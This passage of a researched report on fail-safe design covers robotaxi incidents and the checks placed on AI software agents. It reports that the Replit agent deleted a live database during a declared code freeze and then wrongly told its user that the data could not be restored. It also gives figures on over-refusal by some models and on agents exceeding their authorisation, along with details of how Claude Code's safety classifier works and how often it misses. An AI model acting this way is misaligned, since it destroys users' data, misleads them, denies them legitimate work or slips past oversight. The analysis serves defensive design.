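The pullover was meant as a fail-safe, but it failed open because the car moved without confirming that nobody was underneath. Staying put would have prevented the dragging, though not the first injuries, and would have blocked a lane at half past nine at night.

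Koopman reports that remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. He recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. Designers may have been reluctant to include this wait because the city had strongly criticised Cruise for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. If so, the pressure to avoid one kind of failure made another more likely, much as Uber's worry about false alarms did.

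A rule that a driverless car must never move after a collision would be too simple, because a car stopped in a fast lane after a light scrape may need to move before anyone answers its call for help. The case for waiting is strongest when the car has hit something it can't identify and has then lost track of it.

### How much to trust the Cruise investigation

Most of the public detail comes from reports that Cruise commissioned from Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The law firm's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024). Exponent's report is redacted in places, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The timings are probably sound, since they come from the car's recordings, but the reports are less reliable on whether Cruise should have foreseen the problem.

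California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one of the DMV's stated reasons was that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. That omission may have harmed the company more than the crash did.

In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to collisions. It told federal regulators that with the new software, the car would have stayed where it was. The public never got much evidence on whether the change worked, because Cruise didn't resume its driverless taxi service and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

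### Waymo during the power cut: the cars waited

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may send remote staff a request to confirm that it has made the safest choice.

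The company had introduced these checks early on, when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, cars all over the city began sending requests at once, and some waited in the road for an answer. The payments firm had a similar problem when its three reviewers suddenly faced thousands of cases.

Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually handle them. But *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives Waymo's count of 1,593 stops lasting over two minutes, an average of about two for each of the 829 cars operating in the affected area. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a later city hearing, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars.

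In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove off without anyone having to collect it. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and some of the other stops caused serious trouble too:

- A car blocked firefighters on their way to the substation fire, and they had to move it to let other crews in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo was in its way.
- Another car completely blocked Grant Avenue while a fire engine was trying to reach a burning building nearby.
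- Stopped cars held up city buses and trams in at least seven incidents, one for 41 minutes.

### The second queue

Waymo's emergency hotline was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

The mayor ended up texting Waymo's co-chief executive about individual cars, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended the service just before 6 pm, more than three and a half hours after the substation fire, but reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm. Getting hundreds of cars off congested streets takes longer than refusing new passengers, and every stopped car made it harder for the rest to leave. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that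 some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests remote staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo had also had a warning in an emergency on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

### What the waiting cars could have done instead

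The Waymo cars failed closed. They correctly detected a problem with the signals and stayed stopped when the confirmation they needed wasn't available. This is a good default for a single car on a quiet night, but in a fleet during a blackout it left hundreds of cars as obstructions. The cars all relied on the same remote staff to resolve these stops, and that shared support failed.

If the cars had treated every dark signal as a four-way stop without asking for help, many of the long stops would probably not have happened. Waymo says it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it received. Some of the requests may have been justified despite the 96% figure, for instance where a police officer was directing traffic by hand, and a car that guessed wrong could have hit someone.

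A time limit on waiting would be a reasonable compromise. After 30 seconds, a car could proceed slowly if the junction was clear, or pull up at the kerb if it was not. It would be even better for the car to request help before it reached the junction, while it still had somewhere harmless to stop.

To make the cars less dependent on confirmation, Waymo said it would send them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". At the city hearing in March 2026, it also reported better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car or when it would have more. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how large an emergency it could now handle.

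Even basic counts were hard to get. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo revealed little at a state regulator's conference in January. Waymo initially claimed that its data on stopped cars were confidential, then voluntarily released some of the data.

### Later tests of Waymo's fleet

Two later disruptions had different causes, so they don't show whether the change for dark signals works. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that cars idling in holiday gridlock in July ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A stopped electric car keeps using power for its computers and sensors, so it can stay in a "stable, stopped state" only for a limited time. Once the battery is flat, remote staff can't get the car moving by answering a question.

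Waymo handled floods on 18 November 2026 more cautiously. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 am. At least two cars still got stuck. Taking cars off the road before trouble starts is probably the most dependable fix, because it leaves fewer cars to block roads or send questions. That is much easier to do before a forecast storm than before a substation fire.

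Waymo's fleet has also grown, from just over 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut to more than 4,000 now, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. Unless each car needs help less often, Waymo will need more remote staff to provide the same level of support.

### What UN rules require

The clearest legal duty to stop is in UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. A 2022 amendment, in force since January 2023, raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

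When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally at least ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. The car puts on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, usually braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it would cover about 360 metres in the ten seconds after the request and another 160 while braking at that rate.

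Regulation 157 requires the system to keep driving for a while and then stop, unless a person intervenes. If a collision is imminent, the system must make an emergency manoeuvre, braking fully if necessary. Uber's one-second pause would be very hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the regulation assumes someone is in the driver's seat, so it doesn't cover robotaxis, and the US doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations of this kind.

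A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, including those without a driver, was due for a vote in June 2026. Such regulations take effect at least six months after the UN formally notifies the countries concerned, so this one could not realistically take effect before early 2027. The draft relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. This leaves more room to choose between stopping, pulling over and continuing, much as the airliner rule does.

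### What US rules require

California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles also requires a car to alert its operator if the technology fails, and to be able to come to a complete stop if the operator can't take control. All three companies' cars could do that. The law has no rules on where a car should stop, when it may move again or what should happen if several hundred stop together.

State rules have started to address those gaps. Under AB 1777, whose main provisions apply from July 2026, companies must keep an emergency line available to first responders. If officials send an electronic message marking an emergency area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. On the night of the power cut, the city sent its first such warning about the Grant Avenue fire at 5:32 pm, and a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53.

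San Francisco wants the state to go further and make companies write emergency plans, test them with the city and update them as their fleets grow. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the DMV was drafting standards for remote drivers after the outage. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued that the federal government should also regulate remote operations and require a backup for them.

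As of early 2026, none of the federal vehicle safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) prescribed how an automated driving system must respond to its own failure. After the Uber crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. NHTSA kept those assessments voluntary, though since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes. It can also investigate defects and press for recalls, as it did with Cruise, but it usually does so after something has gone wrong.

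One federal standard addresses Uber's dilemma, because a manufacturer can't pass its tests by ignoring doubtful hazards or by braking for all of them. The rule, issued in 2024, will require automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars, and its original start date was September 2029. In the tests, a car must brake for pedestrians, including at night, and must not brake hard for harmless objects such as a steel plate in the road.

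## Software agents that ask, refuse or proceed

A software agent can usually stop without creating a physical hazard, but it can delete a company's records with a single command. Such an agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, which are requests for actions such as reading a file or changing a database. The model only writes the request, and an ordinary program carries it out, so developers can put checks between the request and the action.

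Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space in a company database, and the model outputs a request to delete a table called "orders_old". Depending on the setup, the request may have to get past a fixed rule, an automated reviewer and a person before the program runs it. Any of these checks can fail, so the developer has to decide what the program should do with the request if one does.

### The permission rule

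A permission rule is a line in a settings file that allows matching requests, refuses them or makes the program ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, a deny rule blocks matching commands in every mode, including one that skips nearly all other checks. If a company using the agent has a deny rule against deleting database tables, a matching request is refused. Rules are unlikely to time out because they are simple comparisons, but they cover only the commands their authors thought of.

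If no rule matches, Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. In auto mode, now the default for interactive use, it sends nearly everything else to an automated reviewer. If auto mode isn't available, the program starts in manual mode and asks the user before most actions.

### The automated reviewer

Claude Code's reviewer is a second language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the design at its launch in March 2026, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve the deletion. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent found the name "orders_old" in the database or made it up.

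The review starts with a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and the classifier then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flagged. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second step cut this to 0.4%. But the second step also let more dangerous requests through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both steps could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

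In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Under the current documentation, a user's agreement counts only if it names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "free up some space" wouldn't authorise deleting "orders_old". An approval normally covers one action. The classifier also blocks some deletion commands with unclear targets until they specify exactly what to delete.

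Claude Code fails closed if the reviewer breaks. It denies the request if the check times out on Anthropic's servers or the answer is unreadable, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable". OpenAI wrote this for authorised cybersecurity work, such as testing a client's network for weaknesses, not for agents in general. The reasoning applies equally to deleting a table, because a delay usually does much less harm than lost data.

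OpenAI reports reviewer timeouts to its programming agent, Codex, separately from refusals, and tells it that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Codex can then determine whether it needs a safer method or just a working reviewer.

A check must also finish before the action it is meant to stop. OpenAI distinguishes blocking checks, which finish before the main agent starts, from parallel checks, which run alongside it to save time. If a parallel check takes two seconds and the agent deletes a database table after one, the check may correctly flag the request, but too late to prevent the deletion. OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

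OpenAI's input checks cover only the first agent in a chain. If that agent passes the job to another, those checks won't cover anything the second agent deletes. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check next to the tool that makes the change.

### After a refusal

A refusal doesn't have to end the job. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for a refusal, and the agent can try something safer, such as listing the largest tables and asking which ones to remove. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

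Letting an agent continue after a block also makes false alarms tolerable, since few people would use an agent that shut down each time. At Claude Code's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 500 harmless requests has about an 87% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

Repeated refusals are more worrying, because the agent may be trying to do something the user doesn't want. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends the turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

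Anthropic originally ended the run at this limit if nobody was there to ask. According to its current documentation, the agent now keeps working, although the action stays blocked. This protects the table but gives an agent that has misunderstood its task more time to do other damage.

### What people approve

If the request reaches a person, the agent has to wait. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the program records a request for approval instead of running the tool, and it can save the agent's state until someone answers. If no one does, the tool does not run, and the agent's saved work is not lost. In unattended runs that start in manual mode, Claude Code denies any request that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

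An approval means little if the person hasn't read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command didn't run anything dangerous. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

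Using both checks would have helped little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16.

The study may exaggerate the problem, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that among real sessions flagged for a safety review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so those who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work.

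Even so, these results make it hard to defend a design that relies on someone reading the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first. Citigroup's traders had the same trouble paying attention to pop-up warnings. People seem to pay more attention to plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although many of those rejections probably reflect preference rather than safety concerns. Reviewers would probably be more effective if they approved the plan and its few irreversible steps instead of being shown every command. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

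### When the command may already have run

After approval, the program sends the command to the database. An error message may show what went wrong, but a timeout leaves it unclear whether the table still exists. The agent should check with a read-only query before it tries again. A second deletion might be harmless, but it could also destroy a new table that someone has since created under the same name. Retrying a payment without checking first could pay the supplier twice.

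According to Anthropic, if the connection fails after the model has finished writing a tool call but before the end of its response, Claude Code keeps the finished part, runs the completed tool calls and continues from their results. It doesn't request the response again because the same tool call could then run twice.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He wrote on X that he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted his live database, which, according to screenshots he posted, held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

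The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion should never have been possible. He said the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

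Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation. The model could take it into account, but nothing between the model and the database enforced it. A database login without permission to delete would have stopped the command whatever the model wrote. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, as is any model's explanation of its own actions.

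Claude Code partly enforces such instructions. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier treats this as a reason to block deployment. But the program can lose the instruction when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee. OpenAI advises developers to set independent limits on the files, networks and accounts an agent can reach.

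An agent working under an employee's login can usually do whatever that employee can. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* mentions a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after an AI tool reportedly deleted a hosting environment. Amazon blamed human error and the employee's broad permissions.

### Informed abstention

Ideally, an agent would notice that it lacked permission or information before a safeguard had to stop it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that current tests discourage this. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that verified it, and an agent that takes extra steps to verify the number may run out of turns. They call the resulting incentive to proceed "compliance bias".

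Their alternative is informed abstention, a pause that blocks the next tool call, names what is missing and leads to a specific next step. They describe three situations that call for it:

- **Missing information:** The user asks the agent to delete "the old table" and there are two. The agent should ask which one.
- **An unconfirmed fact:** The agent can't tell whether the latest backup succeeded. It should run one limited check, then hand over to a person if the answer is still unclear.
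- **Missing authority:** Nobody has approved this particular deletion. The agent should state exactly what it will delete and ask for approval.

In each case the agent responds to an unmet condition rather than to low confidence, so the method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, which agents tend to lack. The firm's policy, not the model, should determine which actions need approval.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea on 144 simulated requests involving staff records and computer systems. In 120, the agent lacked something it needed, and the other 24 were safe, fully authorised versions. Each model worked without a policy, then with written instructions to pause, and finally with a checkpoint that inspected tool calls before they ran. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of hazardous requests stopped, then the share of safe requests completed.

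| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Enforced checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
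| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

Written instructions stopped more hazardous requests but left some models completing almost no safe ones. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe requests without the instructions and one with them, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. With the checkpoint, every model stopped more hazardous requests than it did without a policy, and all except Llama also completed more safe ones.

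The test cases were built around the same three situations the checkpoint is meant to detect, which somewhat favours the checkpoint. The experiment also used so few safe requests that each one changes the result by about four percentage points. "Compliance bias" is an odd name for the Claude models' behaviour, since they refused most safe requests even without a policy.

Using a checkpoint also takes work, because someone has to specify the information and approvals each tool requires. A small team could do this for a few dozen tools, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that with hundreds, the task becomes a separate governance problem.

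### Ambiguous requests without an attacker

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what happens when an agent has to recognise these situations by itself. Most of its tests involve attacks, but 55 tasks have no attacker. In these, the user makes an ordinary request that is vague, urgent or hard to reverse, and an obvious shortcut would do damage. The agents used real tools in isolated environments to work with email, calendars, files and databases. A safe agent would check the current state first, then narrow the task, ask a question or refuse the destructive option.

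| Model | Tasks with an unsafe outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% |
| GLM-5 | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 36.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 60.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.8% |

Even the best model caused harm in 11 of the 55 tasks. The tasks contained no malicious instructions, so defences that look only for those wouldn't have helped.

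The ranking is less certain than the overall problem. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the results, including its own, although Li and colleagues chose it because it agreed best with people in a small pilot. The scoring on these 55 tasks also ignores usefulness, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. This matters especially for Opus 4.6, which completed only 29% of the safe requests in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test when it had no policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

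### The case for failing open

Strict checks also have drawbacks. If an agent answers customers' questions about delivery times, shutting it down whenever its reviewer is unavailable could do more harm than letting a few unchecked answers through. If checking each tool call takes a second, an agent that makes 600 calls also spends ten minutes waiting.

The strongest argument is that people switch off protection that annoys them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. OpenAI similarly writes, in discussing automated code review, that defences often fail because they are impractical.

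Suppose a strict check catches 95% of dangerous actions but 40% of users turn it off, while a lighter check catches 80% and only 5% turn it off (invented figures). If users who turn a check off face similar dangers to those who keep it on, the strict check catches 57% of dangerous actions overall and the lighter one catches 76%.

During an outage, a firm can let through actions that are easy to undo and block the rest, instead of using one default for every action. Claude Code already skips the classifier for most edits in the project folder, partly because programmers can review and reverse them with version control. OpenAI also varies its own network rules for Codex, allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. As with deciding when to ask a person, the choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and a mistake does less harm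 if someone can easily undo it.

Reversibility can be hard to judge, however. Reading a customer's file changes nothing in the database, but if the agent then emails the contents to the wrong person, nobody can take them back. Reversibility also depends on earlier actions. Deleting a table or its backup can be undone while the other exists, but deleting both is permanent. A check applied to each command separately could approve both deletions, so it needs to account for the current state of the system as well.

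### Stopping halfway

Blocking an action can do damage if the agent is partway through a job. Suppose it is moving 10,000 customer records to a new table, deleting each one from the old table as it goes. If the reviewer becomes unavailable after 6,000 records and the program fails closed, neither table is complete. An application that reads the old table would be missing 6,000 customers.

Database transactions are a partial solution. A transaction groups changes so that all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops midway, the database undoes any changes already made. But a transaction can't undo an email or a bank transfer, so the agent should send those only after the database changes have succeeded.

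For larger jobs, the agent can work in stages that each leave the system usable. It could copy all the records, check that the copies match, switch the application to the new table, and keep the old table for a week before deleting it. The application would keep working if the agent stopped between any two stages, as long as new orders went to both tables until the switch. Only the final deletion is irreversible, so a strict check is most useful there and a delay does the least harm.

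Rollback can undo mistakes that get through anyway, as it did for Lemkin. It works best if the agent has no permission to delete the backups and someone regularly tests restoring them. But a company that restores last night's backup loses today's orders unless it has recorded them elsewhere.

If an agent gets approval for the whole job before changing anything, a refusal leaves the system as it was.

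When a paused job resumes, the program needs a record of which steps finished. It can attach a unique reference to each payment so that the bank recognises and ignores a repeat. It should also check that the approval still makes sense. If a request to delete the table "orders_old" waits all weekend and someone approves it on Monday, another program may have started using the table by then.
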